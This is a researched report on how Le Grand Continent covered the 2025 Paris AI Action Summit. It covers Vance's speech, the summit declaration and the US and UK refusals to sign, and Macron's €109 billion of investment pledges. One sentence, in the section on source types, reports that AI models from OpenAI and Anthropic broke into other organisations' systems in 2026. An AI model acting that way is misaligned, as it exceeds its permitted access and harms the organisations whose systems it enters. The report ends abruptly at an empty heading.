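# Le Grand Continent's coverage of the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

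## The review, the summit and the articles that can be traced

Le Grand Continent is an online review of geopolitics, European affairs, law and culture. Gilles Gressani, Mathéo Malik and Pierre Ramond launched it in Paris in April 2019. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence held at the Grand Palais exhibition hall in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of government, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups attended. On the opening morning, the review published a short article, asking in the headline whether France and Europe could find a place in the AI race.

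### The review and its AI series

The three founders were students at the École normale supérieure in 2017 when they set up the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, the think tank that publishes the review. AuréHAL's *Le Grand Continent* record, an entry in the reference catalogue of the French research archive HAL, lists the same publisher but gives a starting date of 2017, the year the think tank was founded. The review has appeared since April 2019. Gressani is its president and Malik its editor-in-chief.

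Le Grand Continent publishes in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Polish, though a given article may appear in only some of these. Its article *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), on how far Europe should try to free itself from foreign technology, was available in French, Spanish and Italian. A search in one language can therefore miss articles, and the only traceable one on the summit is in Spanish.

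Young researchers and academics write much of the review, but politicians, senior officials and artists also contribute. Past contributors include Henry Kissinger, the economist Thomas Piketty, the former World Trade Organization head Pascal Lamy and the novelist Olga Tokarczuk. Some contributors discuss events they took part in. In Le Grand Continent's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, described a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI that France had requested and to which he had summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. He called it the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was "irreversible". The article is useful evidence of French policy, but because Barrot was describing his own initiative, it is weak evidence of whether the policy is working.

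The site sorts its articles by format as well as by theme. Four formats matter most for following an event like the summit:

- Short news analysis. The review calls these pieces *brèves*, and the "Analyses" link at the top of the site leads to them. They take a few minutes to read.
- Essays and studies, in which a named author makes an argument at length.
- Interviews, under the heading *Entretiens*.
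- Annotated texts, usually under *Archives et discours* ("archives and speeches"). The review prints a speech or document at length, with its own introduction and notes.

These headings are loose. Barrot's article carries the *Archives et discours* label, although it is a minister's own essay.

"Puissances de l'IA" is a separate label for the subject, a series within the review's digital section. *Puissance* means both power in general and a state that has it, as in "great power". Victor Storchan wrote at least two of the series' texts in 2026, both under *Archives et discours*. The first, *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (Storchan, 2026), appeared in May and is about the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose diagnosis the review called one of the most alarming in the field. The second appeared on 12 June and is a good example of how an annotated text works.

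*L'intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l'humanité* (Storchan, 2026) is about a new essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The format and the name of the series appear above the headline. In a short introduction below it, the review explains that it was translating the essay and commenting on it because people had been reading and debating it intensely "since yesterday". The byline credits Storchan, who wrote the commentary, so a hurried reader could mistake Amodei's argument for Storchan's.

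An annotated text combines the author's words with the review's notes, so any quotation needs to be attributed to one or the other. For example, the introduction to the Yampolskiy article quotes the line "We are creating something that is capable of replacing us", and adds that it might destroy us. It would be wrong to cite that as Le Grand Continent's view. The review chose the text and supplied the headline and notes, which are fair evidence of what its editors thought worth reading. In the Amodei case, they made that judgement within about a day.

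Le Grand Continent returned to Amodei in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (2026), a 36-minute read from 3 December about his renewed call to slow AI development.

### The summit

Paris was the third in a series of international AI summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. The law firm behind Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025) set out the five themes that organised the work in Paris:

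- public interest AI, which aimed to build open public infrastructure for the sector worldwide;
- the future of work;
- innovation and culture;
- trust in AI, the theme that took in safety and security;
- the global governance of AI.

The Grand Palais meeting was the centre of a longer programme. According to a French Foreign Ministry memo, events ran from 6 to 11 February and included scientific days, a cultural weekend, many side events and a business day. The review gave a slightly different timetable, in which the summit opened on Monday 10 February with a business leaders' day for more than 1,000 executives and entrepreneurs, and closed on Tuesday with a plenary session of government delegations. The ministry treats the business day and the Grand Palais summit separately, so its memo is the safer guide to the programme.

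Fortune (2025) reported that more than 40 heads of state and government attended the summit, along with executives from Meta, Google and OpenAI and hundreds of technology founders. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French text of the summit's final declaration, refers to participants from more than 100 countries, a broader count that includes international organisations, companies, universities and civil society. The United States and the United Kingdom attended but declined to sign the declaration.

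The politicians the review expected included the American vice president, JD Vance; the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing; the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi; Justin Trudeau of Canada; and Olaf Scholz of Germany. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was to come with two of its executive vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné.

### The one traced article

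Only one of Le Grand Continent's articles on the summit from January to March 2025 can be traced. *Inauguración de la Cumbre de Acción sobre IA* (2025) appeared in the review's Spanish edition at 9 a.m. on 10 February. It is a news analysis with an estimated reading time of three minutes and belongs to the Spanish version of the "Puissances de l'IA" series.

The article has no byline, and nothing connects Storchan with it. The account name "florent" appears in the site's data for the article, but that is poor evidence of authorship, because Louis Puel's name appears in the same kind of data for the Security Council article, which Barrot wrote. "florent" may just be whoever put the text online.

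Most of the article lists people and what they were likely to do. It covers the programme and the guests, then Vance, who was likely to criticise European regulation, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The writer expected Altman to defend American leadership in AI against a Chinese alternative and to ask European leaders to think about growth as well as risk. Three days earlier, at the Technical University of Berlin, Altman had brought up the idea of a European Stargate, a counterpart to the $500 billion American data-centre project, but said current rules would make the money hard to raise.

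The writer then turned to France, presenting the summit as Emmanuel Macron's attempt to place the country in the race alongside the United States and China, and mentioned the €109 billion of investment Macron had announced the day before. A chart of large-scale AI models by country follows. The article ends with Mistral AI, the best-known French AI company. Its co-founder Arthur Mensch was to take part in the closing demonstrations with Sundar Pichai of Google, John Elkann of the carmaker Stellantis and Patrick Pérez of the French laboratory Kyutai. Mistral had also just released a mobile app and announced a partnership with Helsing, a European defence start-up.

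The sourcing is uneven. The article footnotes Vance's remark about censorship in Europe to the original interview in the American outlet Breitbart. It also states as fact that Mistral's app was ten times faster than Claude and ChatGPT for certain quick requests, but the footnote cites a post by Mistral. The claim may be true, but a reader who skipped the footnote would not know that it was the company's own promotion.

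The article's publication time limits it more than its length does. Its last recorded change was at 1.19 p.m. on 10 February, before Macron gave the speech that closed the first day and the day before Vance's speech and the final declaration. Everything in the article about what leaders would say in Paris is therefore a forecast.

The text links to two other pieces from the weeks before. One, published on 22 January, covered Stargate and Donald Trump's plans for deregulation. The other, published on 28 January, was a conversation with the AI researcher Gary Marcus about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just unsettled the industry. Both are background to the summit, but neither title indicates that the piece discussed it.

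A single preview does not show how the review judged the summit once it was over, whether the French edition covered it more fully, or whether the editors printed Vance's or Macron's speech as an annotated text. It also does not show that the review paid the summit little attention. Other articles may exist. The review translated an Amodei essay within a day in 2026 and may well have done something similar in February 2025.

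### What each kind of source can establish

Because so little evidence about the summit comes from the review itself, much of it has to come from other sources. Different kinds of document support different claims.

Transcripts are the most reliable evidence of what somebody said. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, began with a few words in French and told the audience he would then switch to English. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, spoke 2,364 words in about fifteen and a half minutes. With the full text, anyone can check whether a phrase in a headline was spoken and what came before it. The original language also matters. The Vance remark in the review's article is a Spanish translation of an English interview, and translating it back would not recover the original words.

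A transcript cannot show whether a speaker was right or did what the speech promised. Announcements have the same limit, since they establish only the size and date of a promise. Macron's €109 billion was a sum for "the coming years", and working out how much of it was spent requires later evidence, such as contracts and building work. Announcements are also advertising. Three weeks before the summit, the French Foreign Ministry wrote in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that Paris would become "the artificial intelligence (AI) capital of the world" for two days.

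An official declaration is good evidence of the wording its signatories could accept, but much weaker evidence of their disagreements, since drafters tend to remove whatever a signatory will not accept. Press reports are usually better evidence of disagreements, although each reporter chooses what to put first. Marion Coste (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, set two reports from 11 February side by side for language students. The Guardian had led with the refusals to sign, and The New York Times with Vance's message that the United States would dominate AI. Both were accurate, but they gave readers different ideas of the day's main event.

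Essays and commentary show how their authors understood events at the time of writing. Barrot wrote in October 2026, after a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents were the stated reason for the Security Council meeting. His argument for international regulation is evidence of what a French minister thought that autumn, not of what the French government or Le Grand Continent thought in February 2025.

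## Speeches and official texts: Vance on regulation and the refusals to sign

Le Grand Continent's preview correctly predicted that Vance would criticise European regulation, though his speech of 11 February also covered other subjects. No page in French or Spanish can be found on which the review published or annotated the speech or the summit's final declaration.

### Vance's argument

Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. He thought that conferences on new technology tended to be too averse to risk, and that restricting AI now would help the companies already ahead and paralyse a promising technology. He then announced four points, on American leadership, regulation, ideological bias and workers.

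Vance claimed that the United States had every component needed for AI, from advanced chip design to algorithms and applications. He said his administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in America and ran on chips designed and manufactured there, though his list of what the country already had included chip design but not chip manufacturing. He expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States, and he credited this lead to light regulation. He said other countries could join as partners, provided that international rules helped developers instead of strangling them.

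This led to Europe. Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies, and he named two European laws:

- The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and places its heaviest duties on the largest ones. Vance objected to its rules on removing content and policing "so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but thought it quite different to stop adults from reading an opinion.
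- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Vance argued that it left small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had simply blocked European users.

Vance's two examples of European regulation were a law on platforms and a law on personal data. Although the speech is remembered as an attack on European AI regulation, he did not name the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses.

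Vance then turned to energy, complaining that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids just as AI needed more of it. In this passage he contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building power plants and chip factories. He was making a claim about which countries would win, and did not discuss any particular danger or explain why it was unlikely.

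As examples of ideological bias, Vance cited image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American systems would be free of such bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech. He said that some governments used AI to censor, spy on people and rewrite history. Some had stolen the technology, he said, and his administration would block them. He warned other countries against cheap equipment subsidised by authoritarian states, such as surveillance cameras and 5G networks, and said that such partnerships meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

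Vance never named China, but the German broadcaster DW connected his warning with DeepSeek, which had made its new reasoning model freely available the month before. That reading is reasonable, especially as Vance then quoted the Silicon Valley adage that people who do not pay for a product are the product, though the adage applies equally to free American services.

Finally, Vance said that AI would never replace human beings. He said it would make workers more productive, which he expected to raise wages, and bring back businesses that had moved jobs abroad. Schools would teach students to supervise AI tools, and workers would have "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions. The only evidence he offered for these promises and predictions was his remark that the most immediate uses of AI in law, medicine and manufacturing mostly supplemented people's work.

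Vance closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He argued that weapons like it were dangerous in the wrong hands but served liberty in the right ones, and that the same was true of AI. He then conceded that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a remark that Wesley Hodges (2025) quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* but that many summaries leave out. But he wanted governments to concentrate on opportunity first.

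The GitHub user lmmx (2025), in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted a version of the speech whose grammar Mistral's chatbot had corrected. This version omits Vance's early remark that he liked to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's conversations, and it replaces "pro-growth policies" with vaguer wording. Anyone translating or annotating the speech from it would have missed one of his plainest statements about deregulation.

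American supporters of the speech liked its break with the earlier agenda. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution. Hodges thought Vance had addressed the European Union, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party, and had criticised all three.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

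Vance's most interesting argument was that established companies are very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. He told the leaders in the room that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments ought to ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

Vance's claim about the effect of rules is plausible. A large company can spread a legal bill over far more customers than a start-up can, so a rule that costs both the same amount hurts the start-up more. Vance used the GDPR as an example of this, but it concerns privacy, and he gave no figures for how many firms had left Europe or failed to grow there.

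The other part is about motive, and his evidence for it was thinner. He named no company, and Sam Altman's complaint in Berlin about European rules is evidence against it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French foreign policy institute Ifri, said American big tech bosses were pushing a "very anti-regulation and very anti-European" agenda. Vance himself complained that the Digital Services Act burdened many of America's most productive technology companies. A law that costs a big company money can still help it by costing its rivals more, but Vance did not try to show that this had happened.

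Vance's advice to check who gains from a proposed rule is sound, but it does not show that safety rules generally protect incumbents. A rule that suits a large company may also prevent harm. Legislators can deal with much of the problem by, for example, exempting small developers or applying the strictest duties only to the most powerful models.

Vance's worry about dominant companies is also in some tension with his wish for a dominant country. London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance’s speech on AI* objected that competition must not be overlooked amid the stress on American dominance. Andrea Colli (2025) went further in *J.D. Vance and the Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that an incumbent in full control of such an important source of power would be tempted to justify that control as being "for the good of mankind". If that temptation is a reason to distrust a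 company, it is also a reason for Europeans to be wary of depending on one country's chips and models.

### Macron's closing speech

The official transcript of Macron's speech quoted earlier dates from 10 February. This report relies on press coverage for his remarks at the close of the summit the next day. That coverage quotes him briefly and includes little of the surrounding argument.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit*, Macron drew three messages from the meeting: it was time to innovate and accelerate rapidly, the world had to build trust, and international governance mattered. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Isalia Stieffatre's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that he called for a "framework of trust"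 that would protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for "mass control".

Reporters contrasted Macron with Vance, and the two did disagree on regulation. Vance treated it mainly as an obstacle to innovation, whereas Macron argued that people would not accept AI without it. But Macron put innovation first in his own list, and DW reported that he too wanted to cut red tape. They were closer still on energy. Vance had asked for reliable electricity, and Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that Macron promoted French nuclear power at the summit with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on the American "drill, baby, drill".

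### What the declaration committed its signatories to

The formal title of the Paris declaration is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the English text, and the Élysée released a French version marked as a translation from English. The text has six numbered paragraphs and runs about two pages, not counting the list of signatories.

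The declaration sets out six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while "avoiding market concentration"; ensuring that AI benefits workers; making it sustainable; and cooperating more closely across borders on governing it. The English passage on market concentration is punctuated so loosely that readers could think concentration drives industrial recovery. In the French, it is clear that avoiding concentration is supposed to help industry.

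Alongside the priorities, nine founding countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI to support shared data, open models, computing power and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. On governance, participants reaffirmed a commitment made at the United Nations to start a global dialogue on AI and set up an independent scientific panel.

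The declaration covers safety in one short paragraph. It describes progress on "Trust and Safety" as a condition for benefiting from AI, commends the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The signatories promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", the only specific risk in the paragraph. The declaration does not mention loss of control over AI systems or their use in cyberattacks or weapons development, and it sets no tests or deadlines for developers. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

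The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) classed the summit statement as a non-binding instrument and recorded that every delegation had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The EU's governments had therefore agreed to a text well before Vance spoke, so his speech probably had little influence on the wording.

### Why the counts of signatories differ

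The official list that Canada and the Élysée published has 60 entries: 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Of the countries, 27 are EU members. China, India, Japan, Brazil and Canada also signed.

The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gave the correct number of countries. The BBC reported 60 countries, which counts the two signatory organisations as states. The Law Gazette attributed 60 signatures to national governments and then added the two organisations, so it counted the organisations twice. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) gave a figure of "more than 60 nations", which matches neither official list, and said they had "ratified" the document, which makes a political declaration sound like a treaty.

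The organisers caused some of the confusion. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), another release dated 11 February, has 73 entries. Estonia appears twice, Cambodia is missing, and the list includes 15 organisations, such as the United Nations, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64. That happens to match the first 64 lines of the longer list, which end with the Council of Europe, if the duplicate entry for Estonia is counted. Late signatures could also explain the difference, since Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée expected more countries might join.

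### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. The Law Gazette reported that it had declined to explain, and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech.

The reported reason is that American officials objected to the wording. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported this on the afternoon of 11 February, citing phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI", but it did not name an official or quote the objection. The account is plausible because the text praised the earlier safety summits, endorsed a United Nations process and had China's signature on it, all of which fit poorly with the speech Vance had just given. But this is an inference from his general views, and it cannot show which sentence Washington would not accept.

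### The British refusal

Britain did explain its refusal to sign. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Downing Street spokesman said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security, and did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the points about governance and national security in almost the same words in a letter to a fellow peer that July, but left out the complaint about opportunity. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

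The rival explanation is that Britain was following the United States. Press reports suggested this before Downing Street had given its reasons, and the two countries refused on the same day, while American steel tariffs were threatening British exports. Downing Street replied, "This isn't about the US." Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* called the story of alignment with Washington "undeniably convenient" but saw reason to doubt it and to look for domestic causes. The government was delaying its own AI bill indefinitely at the time.

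Public statements cannot prove either explanation. A government that had yielded to American pressure would also have denied it, and a minister's letter repeating the February line adds little independent evidence. The separate agreement on sustainability, however, suggests that Britain did not share the reported American dislike of that word, so the two governments may well have had different objections to the text. The Law Gazette said they had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", with Britain finding the declaration too vague.

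A government that refused to sign because the declaration was vague had a good case. The safety paragraph is thin, and the declaration has almost nothing on how AI might threaten national security. A government that considered safety and national security the most important questions would have helped present the text as an adequate international response if it had signed. The declaration's limit to civil uses does not fully answer the British complaint, because criminals and terrorists can misuse civilian systems.

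Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. De Roucy-Rochegonde found Britain's refusal to sign surprising because the declaration from its own Bletchley summit had gone in roughly the same direction. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought that the refusal put Britain's credibility on AI safety at risk. Downing Street and Twycross described what was missing from the text, but neither set out the wording that Britain would have accepted.

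The trade body UKAI also supported Britain's refusal to sign, but mostly for reasons other than weak safety language. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy, and welcomed the chance to keep working closely with American partners. Some support for the refusal therefore came from people who wanted fewer constraints, although the government said the text did too little.

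The double refusal embarrassed France, whatever the motives. De Roucy-Rochegonde called it "a slap in the face for French diplomacy", because the Élysée had wanted an alliance of democracies behind the text. China signed it, but two of France's closest allies did not.

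## Figures: the investments Macron announced and what became of them

Le Grand Continent's preview mentioned the €109 billion that Macron had announced in a television interview on 9 February 2025, but its chart was about AI models, not investment. The review's publisher, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, responded more fully in a policy paper dated 10 February. Victor Storchan, the scientific director of the review's AI series, wrote the paper with two others.

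### How much the think tank thought France needed

In *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) argued that France needed more than twice the sum Macron had announced. They started from computing capacity, measured by the electricity that data centres can draw. They expected American AI data centres to reach 56 gigawatts (GW) in 2028 and, since the French economy is about a tenth the size of the American one, set France a minimum target of 5 to 6 GW. They estimated that each gigawatt of the newest Nvidia chips would cost €40 billion to €50 billion to install. They did not list the investors or separate private from public money.

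Multiplying those figures gives €200 billion to €300 billion. The paper's English summary gives €200–250 billion. Its main text gives €250–300 billion, as does the summary of the French version, *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive*. €200 billion is 1.8 times Macron's total, so "more than twice" is slightly too strong for the range in the English summary.

At the same price per gigawatt, the paper's European target of 20 GW would cost €800 billion to €1 trillion, but the estimate is €500–700 billion in the English version and €600–850 billion in the French. Cheaper, older chips could explain the lower estimates, though neither version includes this explanation.

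### Macron's case for France

Macron used his speech on 10 February to promote France to investors, and left most of the discussion of regulation for the next day. His main argument was France's electricity supply. He said that nuclear plants produced more than 75% of French power, that the supply was low-carbon and controllable, and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. The trade publication DCD put the nuclear share at 65%.

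The figure for France's electricity exports matters more. A 1 GW data centre running continuously uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, so the exports would have covered about ten of them. Over a whole year, France had enough spare electricity for the 5 to 6 GW the think tank wanted. But an annual surplus does not guarantee spare power on a cold January evening or a grid connection for a particular site. Macron told investors that they could plug in because the electricity was ready. Doan and colleagues thought nuclear power would help only if data centres had priority access to it and the state controlled the price of connection. They estimated that setting up a data centre in France took at least five years because of administrative procedures, legal appeals and delays in connecting to the grid.

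Macron accepted that France was usually too slow. His government had identified 35 sites for data centres, and the digital minister, Clara Chappaz, had promised them fast-track planning approval. Macron promised a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy". As DW explained, France had rebuilt the cathedral in five years after the 2019 fire. Macron wanted to build data centres the same way, with a clear deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge.

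The comparison with Notre-Dame is less encouraging than it sounds, since the think tank gave five years as the existing minimum for a data centre. Notre-Dame was also a single building that the state owned and badly wanted to reopen, while the 35 sites needed private investors and grid connections. A bill to speed up approval for the largest data centres had been in parliament since April 2024 without passing both houses.

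Macron also wanted France to train 100,000 data and AI specialists a year, up from 40,000. He urged European companies to buy European technology and mentioned a new agreement between Peugeot, Citroën and Mistral.

### Who promised the money

In the speech Macron described the €109 billion as private investment, both foreign and French, which was not quite right. TechCrunch's *Macron unveils $112B AI investment package, France’s answer to US’ Stargate* added up the pledges public by 9 February, including €10 billion from Bpifrance, the state investment bank.

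The two largest pledges were the least definite. Sifted's *UAE to invest billions building new AI data centre in France* (2025) reported that a French and Emirati consortium would put €30–50 billion into a data centre, with the first tranche to follow in May. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025), citing Macron's administration, reported more cautiously that the Emirati money "might total" €50 billion and that the Canadian investment firm Brookfield had "intentions" to spend €20 billion. Newsio (2025) and the Tunisian outlet Managers detailed several smaller pledges.

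| Investor | Amount | Purpose | Terms | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates, partly through the fund MGX | €30–50 billion | 1 GW data centre and AI campus | Over "the coming years" | Sifted, Firstpost |
| Brookfield | €20 billion | €15 billion of it for data centres | Intention, up to 2030 | Managers, Firstpost |
| Bpifrance | €10 billion | Not specified | Public bank | TechCrunch |
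| Amazon | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure | Plan | Managers |
| Iliad | €3 billion | AI infrastructure | Commitment | Newsio |
| Mistral | "Billions" | Its own data centre | Plan, no exact sum | Newsio |
| Orange and Thales | No figure | Not specified | Macron named them as investors | TechCrunch |

The sums in the table add up to €69–89 billion, leaving €20–40 billion for Mistral, Orange, Thales and any others. The cloud company Fluidstack may account for part of that remainder. It planned a first phase costing €10 billion, according to Sacra's *France's 1 GW Sovereign AI Campus*.

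Macron's total probably counts the Emirati pledge at the top of its range, because the known pledges would otherwise fall much further short of the total. If so, the Emirates and Brookfield accounted for €70 billion, or 64% of the total, though neither had firmly committed to its full amount. Iliad made the clearest promise, of €3 billion.

BeBeez reported that the €109 billion was spread over five years, which would average about €22 billion a year. That was still a lot for France. By comparison, announcements at Choose France, the annual summit where Macron courts foreign companies, had totalled €46.9 billion since 2018, according to a France Diplomatie (2025) dossier.

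### The comparison with Stargate

In the television interview, Macron said that the plan was for France exactly what the $500 billion Stargate project was for the United States, with "the same ratio". By population, he was about right. The United States has five times as many people, so the French equivalent of Stargate would be $100 billion, and €109 billion was worth about $113 billion at the time. By size of economy, he understated the French plan. The American economy is about ten times as large, so the equivalent would be $50 billion, less than half of what he had announced.

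However, Stargate was a single project, while Macron's figure combined many investors' plans across France, so a fairer comparison would include other American spending. Latitude Media (2025) reported that four large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. France's average of €22 billion a year, or about $23 billion, is less than 8% of that, before counting Stargate. Some of the American companies' money would go abroad, which narrows the gap a little. Even so, the pledges would at best have kept France's AI investment roughly in proportion to its economy, and would not have helped it catch up.

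### InvestAI

Ursula von der Leyen announced the European plan on 11 February. She aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion, with €50 billion from the EU and €150 billion from "providers, investors and industry". Fortune (2025) reported that the first EU money would come from existing programmes, so at least part of the public share was not new spending.

The most concrete part was a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training the most complex models. The European Commission (2025) planned about 100,000 of the latest AI chips for each, around four times as many as in the "AI factories" it was already setting up. It compared the partnership to CERN, the European physics laboratory, because scientists and companies of all sizes could use it. Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) put the number of sites at four to five and treated the €20 billion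 as part of the €50 billion.

Each of the four gigafactories would cost €5 billion, or about €50,000 per chip including the building and equipment. Each would hold 100,000 chips, roughly the number Meta was expected to use for its next model, according to the think tank's paper, so each site would have been large by the standards of early 2025. But the newest Nvidia chips draw up to 1.4 kilowatts each, so all 400,000 would need only about 0.6 GW before cooling and other equipment, compared with the 20 GW the think tank wanted Europe to have by 2030.

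The French and European totals may also overlap, since a private data centre in France could count towards both. The French think tank Institut Montaigne nevertheless added them together and described more than €300 billion as "investis" (invested), although most of that money had not been invested when Macron and von der Leyen spoke.

### What had happened by late 2026

There appears to be no official or company account of how much of the €109 billion investors had spent by December 2026, or which pledges they had dropped. Most of the later evidence concerns new plans. In the first quarter of 2025, France had 283 MW of data-centre capacity under construction and another 1.8 GW at an early stage, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte that BeBeez republished. These figures are the baseline for judging later progress.

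Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* reported in June 2026 that the Emirati project's planned capacity had just doubled to 3 GW, three times the size announced before the summit. This suggests that the investors had not withdrawn, but it does not show that a data centre was operating.

The Japanese investment group SoftBank then announced an even larger plan. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) put it at up to €75 billion, out of €93 billion promised at that year's Choose France. UnHerd (2026) gave the capacity as roughly 5 GW. That is about €15 billion per gigawatt, about a third of the think tank's estimate for a site full of new chips. SoftBank's figure may cover buildings and power supply but exclude most of the chips, which its customers would provide. If so, adding it to estimates that include chips would be misleading.

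EGE's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report from a French master's programme in economic intelligence, cited a United Nations figure of $69 billion in French data-centre investment announced in nine months. It also described the €109 billion as "mobilisés" (mobilised) since the summit, which makes the pledge sound like money already committed.

Public spending was far smaller. A French Senate report put the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion. In June 2026 the government announced another €655 million, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory compared with American spending.

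Le Grand Continent's own contributors had raised their estimate of what France needed. *Le prix de l’indépendance à l’âge de l’IA* (2026), by Doan, Storchan and two co-authors, which the review published in September 2026, called for France to raise €620 billion in three years. That is more than €200 billion a year, over nine times the average rate of Macron's pledges. The money would fund their "Prométhée" plan to give France a laboratory able to build the most advanced models. They called the financing entirely realistic. Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l’IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026) was much more doubtful, citing a lack of funding, dependence on foreign technology and the share of the profits that American companies would take.

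Macron was still asking for more investment that December. On the 2nd, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he urged Europe the next day to keep up with the United States and China. Eight European groups joined forces on AI at the Tech Creators summit in Paris, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Macron had made much the same appeal in February 2025, when he called the AI summit "a wake-up call for our European strategy".

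### Objections to the pledges

Much of the early criticism was about where the money came from. The European Conservative's *Macron Touts Major Investments at Paris AI Summit* objected that the investment was largely foreign, which the figures above confirm, and that the government had barely considered France's strategic interests. The French technology newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, complained that the summit had turned into another Choose France and expected people to remember only the €109 billion.

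Others questioned what France would gain. Institut Montaigne argued that data centres were only one link in the chain and that building them would not guarantee strategic control. Multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) claimed that big American technology companies had largely inspired the policy, and that they and the financial sector would benefit most from it.

The government does not seem to have answered these critics directly, though Macron anticipated some of their points in his speech. He said that France wanted to work with American, Chinese and Indian companies, and that it had enough electricity to supply data centres as well as its homes and businesses. He also called for buying European to help local firms share in the growth. But a foreign owner can still choose its customers and suppliers, so these points do not settle who would control the computing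 power.

Without foreign money, however, France would have had far less to invest in AI. French public spending on AI was a small fraction of what the Emirates and Brookfield had offered, and even the Prométhée plan, whose stated aim was independence, relied on international capital as well as French savings.

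## Analysis: the move from safety to investment and rivalry

The Paris summit emphasized investment, whereas governments at the two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, had concentrated on preventing serious harm from the most powerful AI systems. Le Grand Continent has no traceable essay or interview on this change. Over the next two years, its contributors wrote a good deal about AI risk, American power and European dependence, but usually in response to later events.

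### What governments and companies agreed

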